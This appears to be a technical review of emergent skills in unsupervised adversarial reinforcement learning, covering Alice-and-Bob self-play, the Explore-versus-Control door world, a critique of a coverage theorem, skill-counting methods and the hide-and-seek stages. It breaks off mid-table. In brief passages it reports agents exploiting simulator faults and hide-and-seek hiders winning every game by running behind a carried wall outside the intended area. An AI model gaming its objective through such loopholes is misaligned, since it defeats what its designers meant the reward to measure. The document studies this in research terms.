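# Emergence of complex skills in unsupervised adversarial training: tracking behaviours and judging what they mean

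## Learning against an opponent without a task reward

Unsupervised adversarial training methods teach a program to act by having it compete with another program, without rewarding it for completing any outside task. They are a form of reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. Most of the work takes place in video games and physics simulators, where a computer can play millions of rounds. Researchers report that the competing programs pick up skills nobody specified, such as locking a door or building a shelter out of boxes.

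An agent is the thing that acts, such as a character in a maze or a simulated robot arm. At each step it receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and takes an action, such as a move to the left. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and learning means adjusting those numbers. The reward is a number that the agent receives after an action or at the end of a round, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. An episode is one complete round, from a starting position to an end.

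Researchers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and compare early ones with late ones to see what has changed. Training also depends on chance, because the network starts from random numbers and its first actions are close to random. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. Runs with different seeds can produce quite different behaviour, so a result that holds across ten seeds is much stronger evidence than a result from one.

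Designers usually write a reward with a task in mind, and the standard example is the score in a video game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) call this kind of reward extrinsic in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, such as a bonus for reaching a place it has rarely visited or for meeting an observation it failed to predict.

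"Unsupervised" here means that training uses no extrinsic reward for an outside task. The agent's reward comes from the contest itself. "Adversarial" means that one policy gains where the other does badly. Two-player games are not always adversarial in this sense. When Burda and colleagues rewarded both paddles in the video game Pong for surprising events and not for winning points, the rallies grew longer until the game software malfunctioned. In many contests the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the learner, which is called self-play.

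"Adversarial training" is also a common name for a different method, in which engineers train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories) on inputs altered to cause mistakes. The engineers know the correct label for each altered input and want the classifier to keep giving it, whereas a policy in a contest is not given correct answers to learn from.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is a borderline case of learning without a task reward. Simulated teams played hide-and-seek. The hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Hiding is a task, but the case belongs here because the skills of interest involved boxes and ramps, and the reward depended only on whether hiders were seen, not on how the agents used those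 objects.

### Two ways for a lone agent to get stuck

A single agent could generate its own reward from surprise, without an opponent, and researchers tried that first. A model learns to predict observations, and the surprise of an observation is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, an observation with probability 1 scores 0, one with probability 0.5 scores about 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 scores about 6.9.

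A novelty-seeking agent is rewarded for surprise, and in many games this is enough for it to learn to play well. Burda and colleagues ran such agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, without showing them the score or telling them when a game had ended. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated with every hit, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. A reward for surprise therefore favours keeping the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to require skilled play to reach new sights, so agents that seek novelty also learn skills. In a few games, however, the novelty-seeking agents did worse than random play.

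An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck on pure noise instead of learning skills, which is known as the "noisy TV" problem. Suppose a maze contains a television with 30 channels and a button that picks one at random. The agent's model gradually learns to predict the rest of the maze, so surprise there falls towards zero. At the television, the best possible prediction gives each channel a probability of 1/30, so every press yields a surprise of log 30, or about 3.4, however long the agent has been pressing the button. An agent that maximises surprise should therefore stay at the television for good.

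Burda and colleagues built a version of this trap in a maze with nine rooms and a reward in the last one. Without a television in the maze, agents that received a surprise bonus on top of that reward typically learned to reach the goal every time. Adding a television and an action to change the channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. So some agents can escape the trap, at least when they also have an outside reward.

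Attempts to fix the noisy-TV problem have had mixed results. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and describes several attempts. An early one rewards the agent only for prediction errors that shrink over time, since errors about noise never do. A later one predicts only the features of the world that the agent can affect, which helps unless the agent can control the source of the noise. That weakness prompted random network distillation, which scores how unfamiliar an observation is without predicting the next one. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this method in a maze where the agent could call up a screen of white noise at any time, and the noise still produced the highest intrinsic reward. The modified method proposed in the paper also favoured the noise, but less strongly,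 and did far better at the maze.

The opposite design rewards the agent for low surprise, and its characteristic failure is called the "dark room". The name comes from an argument about brains. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the theory that living things act to minimise surprise, and its critics' objection that an animal should then find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, which animals don't do. Defenders reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that an animal has prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, that make being shut in a dark room very surprising.

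That reply may work for the theory of the brain, but it helps much less with an artificial agent that has no such built-in expectations. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built an agent that fits its model only to what it has seen in the current episode. Its reward for each new state is log *p*, the log probability the model assigns to that state. They note that such an agent may reach low surprise trivially in an environment where nothing happens by itself, so they chose environments that deteriorate when left alone. In Tetris, the pieces pile up unless somebody clears them, and the agent learned to play successfully without any reward for doing so. In a scenario from the shooting game Doom, it learned to avoid enemy fireballs. An agent that seeks novelty would have nothing to learn in such environments, because they keep surprising it whatever it does.

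A novelty seeker thus learns most in environments where finding new observations takes effort, and a surprise minimiser in environments where keeping observations predictable takes effort. Each learns little when its goal takes no effort. An opponent can create disturbances in an environment that has none. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) cite both failures in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* as their reason for training a surprise-seeking policy against a surprise-reducing one.

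An opponent also keeps giving the learner new problems. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* with a solitaire version of the board game Go. A single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues call the sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another an autocurriculum. Self-play is a convenient way to create one, since an opponent copied from the learner is never far above or below its level.

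The sequence of problems may repeat instead of progressing. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, meeting the same three problems forever. Something similar can happen in richer games if a policy loses the ability to beat opponents it used to beat. Leibo and colleagues report that, to avoid this, successful self-play systems generally train against a wide range of older versions as well as the latest.

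### Alice and Bob

Asymmetric self-play is the simplest contest to follow in detail. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) let two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. In a small maze, one of their environments, Alice might first walk to a switch, turn on the light, open a door and then issue a STOP action, which hands control to Bob. In the "reverse" version, Bob must put everything back as it was. In the "repeat" version, the simulator resets the maze and Bob must recreate the state Alice left it in. Alice sets the task by carrying it out, so nobody has to list tasks or invent a language for describing them. However, the method needs an environment that can be reset or one in which actions are more or less reversible.

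Two formulas define the rewards:

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B \qquad\qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

Here $t_A$ is the number of steps Alice takes before stopping, and $t_B$ is the number Bob needs to finish. The constant $\gamma$ only sets the scale of the rewards. An episode has a maximum length $t_{Max}$, and if Bob runs out of time, $t_B$ is set to $t_{Max} - t_A$. Bob therefore loses a little reward with every step, and Alice gains reward when Bob takes more steps than Alice did.

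For the maze, Sukhbaatar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and $t_{Max}$ to 80. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 25, Bob's reward is −0.1 × 25 = −2.5 and Alice's is 0.1 × (25 − 10) = 1.5. The rewards for other rounds under the same settings are as follows.

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | $t_B$ | Bob's reward | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | finishes in 10 | 10 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | finishes in 25 | 25 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
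| 10 | fails | 70 | −7.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | fails | 50 | −5.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | fails | 40 | −4.0 | 0 |

Alice gets no reward for a task that Bob can do as fast as Alice. The reward is highest for a short task that Bob fails. When Bob fails, Alice's reward is $\gamma\,(t_{Max} - 2t_A)$, or zero if that is negative, so in the maze each extra step Alice takes lowers it by 0.2. Alice's best policy is therefore to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, where simplicity is measured by the number of steps. Once Bob has learned that task, Alice gets no more reward for it and has to find a slightly harder one, which creates an autocurriculum with two participants.

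In a training run that Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined closely, the tasks did grow in this way. At first Alice touched none of the objects in the maze, then one, and later two and three, and she took longer before the handover. When the researchers replaced her with a policy that acted at random, it never used more than one object. A learning Alice was also more useful in a simpler test, a corridor of 25 positions. There, a random Alice helped Bob a little at first but then held him back, because random steps seldom lead far and he never had to make a long trip. The maze pattern comes from a single run, though, and Bob's training was not wholly unsupervised, because the researchers mixed the contest with episodes of an ordinary rewarded task. They wanted to see whether the contest helped Bob learn that task faster, and it did.

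In a small world, the contest should end with Bob knowing the quickest way from any state to any other. Suppose neither policy can do better unless the other changes. Alice must then be earning nothing, since a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could still improve. But if Bob took longer than necessary between some pair of states, Alice could earn a positive reward by setting that task and taking the quickest route, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes a finite number of states, no randomness, starting positions that cover the whole world, and a policy stored as a table with a separate entry for every situation.

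Real training meets few of those conditions. Policies change in small steps, and Alice has an incentive to find one hard task but not to cover all of them. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues applied the method to a simulated swimming worm, Alice settled on a preferred direction and Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Randomness is a more serious problem. Fickinger and colleagues found that asymmetric self-play can fail in environments with random elements because, in a version of the noisy television problem, Alice can win easily by producing random sequences that Bob has little hope of matching.

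Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, moved the game to a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice received 5 points whenever Bob failed to recreate Alice's arrangement of objects. Bob learned to stack blocks and solve many other tasks that the team had kept out of training. Bob was also trained to imitate Alice's movements on goals that Bob had missed. When the team removed this imitation, Bob solved none of the block tasks, so the contest alone does not explain the result. Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, later used the same game to train reusable movements in simulation, and these also worked on a physical arm.

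In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward also measures success. If a program is rewarded for winning at chess and it wins, it has learned to play chess. Alice's reward measures only how far Bob lags behind her. To find out what either policy had learned, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to come up with a measure, the number of objects Alice touched, and Plappert and colleagues had to design test tasks by hand. Other researchers might have chosen different measures and reported different skills. When no reward specifies a skill, researchers need another way to tell whether one has appeared and what its appearance shows.

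## Emergence: why competition produces behaviour that no reward names

Researchers often say that skills such as locking a door "emerge" from competition, but they use the word in several senses. Here, a behaviour emerges when the reward does not specify it and the agent learns it because another policy has made it useful. The second condition excludes some well-known cases, such as a lone surprise minimiser that learns to clear rows in Tetris. Its reward doesn't specify clearing rows, but the behaviour is useful because of the falling pieces, which don't learn as an opponent in a contest does.

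A behaviour is emergent in the sense used here if it would have brought no advantage had the other policy acted differently. This is a claim about the behaviour's cause, and it does not imply that the behaviour was unexpected or sudden. Somebody who builds a world with a noisy room, a quiet room and a door between them may well guess what a surprise minimiser will do with the door, while an agent with an ordinary task reward and no opponent can astonish its designers, for instance by exploiting a fault in the simulator. Similarly, Alice's tasks in the maze grew gradually, while success at an ordinary rewarded task can jump abruptly during training.

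### Two policies in one body

In Adversarial Surprise, a method by Fickinger and colleagues, two policies called Explore and Control take turns choosing the same agent's actions. Their scores come from a density model, which estimates how probable each observation is.

1. The program starts a fresh density model and empties the buffer, the store of observations from which the model learns.
2. Explore acts for *k* steps. It gets no reward for anything the agent sees during them.
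3. Control takes over wherever Explore has left the agent, and also acts for *k* steps. The first half of this turn does not count.
4. In the second half, Control receives log *p*(*o*) for each observation *o*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives it. The program adds the observation to the buffer and refits the model.
5. Explore receives the negative of Control's total, credited to the last step of Explore's own turn. The policies then alternate again until the episode ends.

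Whatever Control gains, Explore loses. As a formula, the game is

$$\max_{E}\;\min_{C}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,S(o_1)+S(o_2)+\dots+S(o_k)\Big],\qquad S(o)=-\log p(o)$$

$E$ and $C$ are the policies of Explore and Control, $o_1$ to $o_k$ are the observations during one of Control's turns, and $S$ is the surprise of each observation. The expression in brackets is Control's total surprise. Explore maximises its expected value and Control minimises it. The formula sums over Control's full turn, but the working version counts only the second half. Fickinger and colleagues found this helpful because it lets Control take actions that raise surprise briefly and lower it later, such as crossing a noisy room to reach a switch.

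The timing of the rewards is meant to prevent both failures seen in agents trained alone. Explore gains nothing by standing in front of a flashing light, because its reward depends only on what Control sees afterwards. If Control can easily walk away from the light or turn it off, Explore has to find something harder to deal with. Control cannot stay in a dark room for good, because Explore soon takes over the agent again.

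The density model learns only from the counted steps of Control's turns. In the grid worlds described below, it consists of 49 distributions, one for each cell of a 7-by-7 view, each covering 12 possible contents. Both policies receive the model's current parameters, the last four observations and the current step number as input. Control can therefore learn to base its actions on what already counts as familiar in this episode.

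### The door and the switch

The clearest example of emergence in the paper comes from MiniGrid, a family of simple worlds made of square cells. Fickinger and colleagues gave the agent a noisy room and a dark room with a door between them. Every episode starts in the noisy room with the door open, and the door's position changes between episodes, so Control has to look for it each time. Control acts for the first 32 steps of each 96-step episode, Explore for the next 32 and Control again for the last 32.

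Training went through three phases, leaving aside how sharp the boundaries between them were. At first the agent moved about at random. In the second phase, Control learned to find the door and take the agent into the dark room during its first turn, which a lone surprise minimiser can also learn. But Explore learned to return to the noisy room and move as far from the door as possible, so that Control could not reach the quietest state before the counted steps began. In the third phase, Control took the agent into the dark room and shut the door, still within its first turn.

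Fickinger and colleagues describe this last behaviour as locking the agent in, but Control just closes the door, and they claim only that this makes it harder for Explore to learn to reach a surprising state. The reward for closing the door comes late. The dark room is quiet whether the door is open or shut, so closing it changes nothing for Control during its first turn, and the benefit arrives after Explore has had its turn. The published algorithm adds up Control's reward over the whole episode, so an early action can receive credit for low surprise much later.

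The order of events fits the claim that Explore gave Control a reason to lock the door, but doesn't prove it. Locking the door requires going to the dark room and taking another action, so Control might simply take longer to learn it. Control might also have a reason to shut the door without any opponent. If the agent can see the noisy room through the open doorway, shutting the door lowers surprise immediately. A run in which Explore acts at random would help separate these explanations. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made that comparison with a random Alice in their maze, but Fickinger and colleagues don't report one for the door.

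Their second experiment measured control of the environment more directly. Some rooms contained lights that changed colour at random and a switch that stopped them, and the researchers counted how often the agent flipped the switch. Agents trained with random network distillation never learned to flip it, since that method rewards novelty and stopping the lights makes a room less novel. Agents trained with asymmetric self-play did not learn to flip it either. Fickinger and colleagues explain that steady lights would make Alice's final state easier for Bob to copy, so Alice does better by leaving the switch alone.

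SMiRL, the lone surprise minimiser, learned to flip the switch and did so about as often as the standard form of Adversarial Surprise. Adversarial Surprise flipped it more often only when the researchers emptied the buffer after every round (one turn each of Explore and Control). When the buffer lasts for a whole episode, Control can also keep surprise low by returning to familiar observations. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that emptying the buffer each round removes this option and strengthens the incentive to stop the lights immediately.

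The switch is therefore much weaker evidence for emergence through competition than the door is. A lone agent has the same incentive to flip the switch and learns to do so. The extra flips might come from the shorter memory rather than the contest, and the comparison includes no SMiRL agent with an equally short memory. Explore might also create more opportunities for flips by repeatedly taking the agent to rooms where the lights are still flashing. Fickinger and colleagues also ran six seeds for each method and environment but compared only the best three, so their results show what a method can achieve in good runs but not how often it fails.

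### When locking starts to pay

A simplified version of the door world shows how Explore can change the value of an action without changing the reward formula. Surprise is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2. Suppose Control is penalised 4 bits for each counted step in the noisy room, which is the surprise of seeing one of 16 equally likely pictures, and nothing for each step in the dark room. As in the experiment, 16 steps count in each of Control's two turns. Suppose also that Explore cannot get out once the door is shut.

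| Control's behaviour | Explore's behaviour | First turn | Second turn | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the noisy room | Any | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Goes to the dark room | Stays close by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the dark room | Takes the agent 20 steps away | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Goes to the dark room | Takes the agent 32 steps away | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Goes to the dark room and locks the door | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

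The first 16 steps of Control's second turn are not counted. If the way back to the dark room takes *d* steps, with *d* between 16 and 32, Control spends *d* − 16 counted steps in the noise and loses 4(*d* − 16) bits. It loses 16 bits at a distance of 20 steps and the full 64 at a distance of 32.

Going to the dark room saves Control 128 bits from the start, so Control has a strong incentive to learn this first. While Explore stays close by, locking the door saves nothing more because Control's cost is already zero, so training doesn't favour policies that lock it. Once Explore has improved enough to take the agent 20 steps away, locking the door saves 16 bits, and at greater distances it saves up to 64.

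Explore's progress depends on Control in the same way. While Control stays in the noisy room, its second turn totals 64 bits wherever Explore leaves the agent, so Explore gains nothing from a long trip. The trip becomes worthwhile only after Control has learned to go to the dark room. Each of these behaviours creates the incentive for the next, which is how an autocurriculum can work with one fixed reward formula.

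The calculation leaves out a good deal. In the real experiment, the penalty for a step depends on a model that changes throughout the episode. Even the dark room carries a penalty at first, because a new model has not yet learned to expect it. But after 16 counted steps in the dark, the model gives a flash of colour a much lower probability than 1 in 16. The penalty for being pulled back into the noise would then be more than 4 bits a step at first, and locking would be worth more than the table indicates. An untrained Explore policy would also wander far away now and then, so locking would have a little value from the beginning. It is hard to say whether a learner could detect such a small value among all the other variation in its reward.

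The most doubtful simplification is that a shut door stays shut. Explore drives the same body as Control, and according to the paper, the agent can open the doors in its grid worlds, so a shut door would only delay Explore. If finding and opening it took 6 extra steps, Explore could get at most 26 steps away in its turn of 32, and Control's loss would be at most 4 × (26 − 16) = 40 bits instead of 64. Shutting the door would still be worthwhile, but Explore would have a new skill to learn, and the third phase might not be the last.

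### What the coverage theorem assumes

Fickinger and colleagues also prove a theorem about how widely the agent will roam if both policies play perfectly. It distinguishes the state, which is the true situation of the world, from the observation, which is what the agent sees of it. The first assumption is that no observation can occur in two different states. The variety of what the agent sees then splits into two parts:

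$$H(o) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[H(o \mid s)\right] + H(s)$$

*H* is entropy, or average surprise. The first term on the right measures how noisy the visited states are on average, and the second measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over different states.

The formula explains why an agent that only maximises the entropy of its observations gets stuck. For example, an agent might move between four quiet rooms that each show a single picture and a noisy room that shows any of 16 pictures at random. Entropy is highest when all 20 pictures appear equally often, so the agent should spend 80% of its time in the noisy room. If the noisy room had a million pictures, the agent would hardly ever leave it.

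Adversarial Surprise avoids this if Control can always find somewhere quiet. Fickinger and colleagues define a dark room as any state whose observations are as predictable as those of any state in the world. They assume three things about dark rooms, with *T* as the length of Control's turn:

- Every state has a dark room nearby, meaning that the agent can travel between the two within *T* steps in either direction.
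- From every state, the agent can be sure of reaching some dark room in exactly *T* steps.
- Whenever the agent can reach a dark room from a state within *T* steps, it can also get back to that state within *T* steps.

The proof starts from the fact that Control can end its turn in a dark room wherever Explore leaves the agent, so the noise term is always at its minimum. Explore can then increase entropy only by making Control finish in many different dark rooms. Its best strategy therefore gives every dark room some chance of a visit. Since every state has a dark room nearby, the agent gets within *T* steps of every state.

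The theorem guarantees only that the agent comes within *T* steps of every state, so it may never enter many of them. When *T* is 32 and the world is a small grid, the agent could meet this guarantee without leaving a single room. Some descriptions of the result are stronger. For example, Fickinger and colleagues write in an abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference that, under certain assumptions, the game pushes the agent to explore the underlying states fully.

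The proof also seems to have a gap. It treats Explore as free to choose how the agent's visits are spread over the dark rooms, but Control also affects this. If two dark rooms can be reached from everywhere, Control can always go to the same one, and the spread that Explore is supposed to maximise falls to zero. Coverage still holds in this example because the third assumption puts every state within *T* steps of the chosen room, but the published argument does not address the general case.

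The door world fits the assumptions badly. When the agent faces a wall in the dark room, it sees the same thing whether the door behind it is open or shut. The first assumption rules out two different states sharing one observation. A door that locked permanently would break the assumption about getting back, since the agent could enter the dark room and never return to the noisy one. If the agent can reopen the door, that assumption may hold, but then locking the door only delays the agent.

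The theorem would not predict locking even in a world that met all its assumptions. Only the last step of Control's turn counts in the theorem, and by assumption Control can always be in a dark room by then. Control would therefore lose nothing if the agent were taken to the far corner of the noisy room or the door were left open. In the experiment, the trip hurt Control because scoring began halfway through the turn, before Control could get back. So the paper's best example of emergence depends on a shortage of time that the theorem's assumptions rule out.

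A theorem about optimal play is also of little use for predicting what two neural networks will learn. It assumes that Explore can choose where Control's turn starts without having to walk there, and that each side finds its best strategy. In training, the two policies might settle on something worse, or keep cycling as each adapts to the other. The theorem doesn't cover the order in which behaviours appear.

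Evidence about learned play must come from experiments. In randomly generated grids with dark rooms and noisy rooms, Adversarial Surprise visited more rooms than random network distillation, SMiRL or asymmetric self-play, both over all of training and within single episodes. Noise distracted random network distillation and asymmetric self-play, while SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face the wall. Fickinger and colleagues also report higher scores than the baselines in several Atari games and a Doom scenario. The room counts are consistent with the theorem's general conclusion, but they come from the best three of six runs.

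### Mixing the two goals without a contest

One objection is that the contest may be unnecessary. If a good agent needs both to seek surprise and to avoid it, a designer could reward it for each in turn. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this with one network in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. The network receives a list of random numbers as an extra input, and different lists produce different patterns of movement. When the numbers are between 0 and 1, the agent gets a reward for surprise, which Zhao and colleagues measure by how far each change of state lies from the most similar ones on record. When the numbers are between −1 and 0, the reward has the opposite sign. The agent seeks surprise in the first half of each episode and avoids it in the second.

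Zhao and colleagues compared their method, MOSS, with Adversarial Surprise. They trained each method without a task reward on a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, then trained it for 100,000 steps with the reward for a particular task. MOSS scored higher on average than both Adversarial Surprise policies on 11 of 12 tasks, over 12 seeds. The table shows four of the tasks and includes CIC, the purely surprise-seeking method that MOSS builds on.

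| Task | Adversarial Surprise (better policy) | CIC | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 247 | 535 | 531 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 296 | 376 | 485 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 353 | 460 | 635 |
| Arm, reach bottom right | 166 | 150 | 150 |

This counts heavily against Adversarial Surprise as a way of preparing robots for later tasks. It is weaker evidence on whether a contest is better or worse than a mixture. CIC has no surprise-avoiding part, yet it beats both Adversarial Surprise policies on ten of the 12 tasks, so much of the gap must come from other differences between the methods. These simulated worlds are also deterministic and do not change by themselves, so Control has little to do. Zhao and colleagues tested MOSS in two Doom scenarios with enemies and fireballs, where it beat a purely surprise-avoiding version of CIC, but they did not run Adversarial Surprise there.

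A fixed timetable is poorly suited to environments that require much more of one goal than the other. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) let the agent choose between the goals at the start of each episode, based on which has moved entropy further from the level that a random agent produces. If a random agent ends an episode with an entropy of 10, and seeking surprise raises this to 13 while avoiding surprise lowers it to 4, the relative changes are 30% and 60%, and the agent will come to favour avoiding surprise.

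The rule worked in a maze, where the agent learned to seek surprise and found the exit, and in Tetris, where it learned to avoid surprise and survived. On a large map, the agent also caught more than half of the randomly moving butterflies, because each catch makes the scene more predictable. On a small map, the rule did not clearly favour seeking or avoiding surprise, because both changed entropy by roughly the same amount. The adaptive agent settled on seeking surprise there, so it kept away from the butterflies. In several simplified Atari games, including Seaquest and Space Invaders, changes in entropy were only weakly related to the score.

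Both papers argue that adversarial training is unstable or difficult, but neither measures instability in this case. Hugessen and colleagues ran no comparison with Adversarial Surprise, and Zhao and colleagues support the claim by citing a paper about generative adversarial networks, programs that learn to produce images. Instability is still a reasonable worry for any pair of policies that learn against each other.

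An agent can also be trained without a contest by rewarding it only for surprise that its model can learn from, which was the early remedy for the noisy television. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines this reward, called learning progress, as the log probability of an observation after the model has learned from it minus the log probability before. This difference is zero for pure noise.

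*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) argues that switching between two rewards, as MOSS and the adaptive agent do, keeps changing the agent's learning problem. Its method, PRIME, uses a single reward for information about how the world works, with a penalty for randomness that learning cannot remove. The agent explores while there is something to learn and then prefers predictable outcomes, so it should move from seeking surprise to avoiding it without a schedule or an opponent.

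Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on small versions of the maze and butterfly worlds, with 15 seeds. PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, against 2.29 for a random walker, and at its best it reached the maze's exit in 79% of episodes. However, random network distillation did nearly as well with the butterflies (3.26) and reached the exit every time at its best, so tests in these two worlds can't show that the new reward is needed. PRIME's success rate in the maze also fell to 4% by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected such a decline, since an agent that has learned everything about a maze has no further reason to walk through it. They left a comparison with the switching methods to later work.

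These alternatives make it hard to argue that an agent needs an opponent to explore well. But they do not reproduce the sequence in the door world, and there are reasons to expect that they wouldn't. In MOSS, the agent seeks surprise in the first half of an episode and is not rewarded for the trouble this causes in the second half, so it has no incentive to look for places from which it cannot recover in time. Shutting the door would also bring no later benefit, because nobody drives the agent away after the second half. The adaptive agent pursues one goal for a whole episode, so it has nothing to shut out when it avoids surprise, and PRIME has no second policy.

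It is less clear that the second policy has to be an adversary. A noise-seeking policy whose reward did not depend on Control's would also take the agent back to the noisy room during the middle 32 steps, and that might be enough to make Control shut the door. If so, locking would still be emergent in the sense used here, because another policy would have made it useful to Control, but the zero-sum reward would not be necessary. The zero-sum reward also puts pressure on Explore to keep finding new difficulties after Control has overcome the old ones. To measure how much that pressure contributes, one could train Control against a noise-seeking policy in the two-room world and compare the result with the original contest.

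## Defining a skill and counting it over training

To compare Control trained against Explore with Control trained against a simple noise-seeker, researchers would have to count how often each version shuts the door. Some shut doors will be accidents, and a policy that leaves the door open may still be able to close it, so the count is only useful if researchers define what they are counting.

An event is a single occurrence in a recording, such as the door closing at step 27. A behaviour is a recognisable pattern in a recording, such as entering the dark room and then closing the door. A strategy is a way of doing well in the contest, and different behaviours can serve the same strategy. For example, Control could keep the noise away by shutting the door, or by taking the agent so deep into the dark room that Explore has little time left after getting out.

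A skill is a behaviour that an agent produces reliably, across a stated range of situations and with a stated result. A capability is something the agent could do under suitable conditions, even if it never does so in ordinary play.

### Turning a shut door into a number

For the door world, one could write the result as a condition on the recording at step 32, the last step of Control's first turn: the door is closed, the agent is in the dark room, and the noise is outside. A program can check this in the simulator's records without anybody watching the episode. Without the agent's position, the condition would also count episodes in which the agent shut itself out. The time matters because Explore takes over at step 33 and might close the door for other reasons.

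The range of situations could be the one used in the experiment, with the door in varying places. If the door never moved, a high count might only mean that the agent had memorised a route. Finally, the definition needs a threshold, such as 80 successes in 100 episodes. The number is arbitrary, but stating it lets other people repeat the count. A sample of 100 is also fairly small. A checkpoint with 80 successes could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so one with 76 successes is not clearly worse.

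*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a system's capabilities in a similar form, as preconditions that hold before the system acts and effects that follow. Its method counts a goal as reachable if the system reaches it even once in a set of simulations. That is a sensible test of whether something is possible, but an agent that shuts the door once in 100 episodes doesn't have a skill in the sense used here.

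*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, separates stable success from lucky guesses by requiring a success rate above a fixed margin. It also uses the rule that after no successes in *K* tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*K*, at 95% confidence. If an early checkpoint produces no locked doors in 100 recordings, its agents might still lock the door in up to 3% of episodes. Claiming that a behaviour was absent before some point in training therefore requires many recordings from before that point.

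Accidental successes are the first hard case. An untrained agent sometimes wanders into the dark room and closes the door, and the recording may look just like one of a skilled agent, so only the success rate distinguishes the two. Suppose an untrained policy meets the condition in 4% of episodes and a later checkpoint does so in 12%. The behaviour has become more common, but the agent still fails most of the time and falls short of the 80% threshold for having acquired the skill. The 12% would be hard to interpret without the untrained policy's 4% for comparison.

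A policy that could lock the door but has no reason to is harder to classify. If both rooms are quiet, shutting the door keeps no noise out. The condition requires noise outside, so the count should exclude these episodes rather than treat them as failures. But the reason can also disappear during training. If Explore stops taking the agent far away, a policy that used to shut the door may gradually stop doing so. The skill is then gone by this count, but the network may have kept most of what it needs to lock the door, and might start again after a few updates if Explore became more disruptive.

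Ordinary play can't reveal a capability of that kind. Researchers could make locking worthwhile again and see whether this policy learns to lock faster than an untrained one. Baker and colleagues used roughly this idea in the transfer tests they gave their hide-and-seek agents.

Failures are similarly ambiguous. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes an agent that fails to find a reward hidden behind an obstacle. The agent may not understand that the reward still exists, or it may have poor memory or navigate badly. Similarly, a policy that leaves the door open may have failed to find or operate it, or may have had nothing to gain from closing it.

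### Hide-and-seek

The best-known sequence of emergent skills comes from the hide-and-seek study, which counted them much less strictly. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents could move, grab an object in front of them and lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each agent saw whatever was in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone.

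An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the objects. The reward of +1 or −1 applied on each of the other 144 steps, so a hider's total for an episode ranged from −144 to +144, not counting a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside an 18-by-18-metre square. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), early versions of the playground had no such boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever, which won them every game.

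With a boundary in place, Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play and distinguished six stages. The table gives the approximate number of episodes before each stage and the statistic that best fits that stage.

| Stage | Episodes | What the agents did | Matching statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders fled and seekers chased them | None of the object statistics |
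| Shelter building | 25 million | Hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them | Boxes moved and locked in preparation |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers dragged a ramp to the shelter and jumped in | Ramp movement in play |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders took the ramps to the edge and locked them | Ramps locked in preparation |
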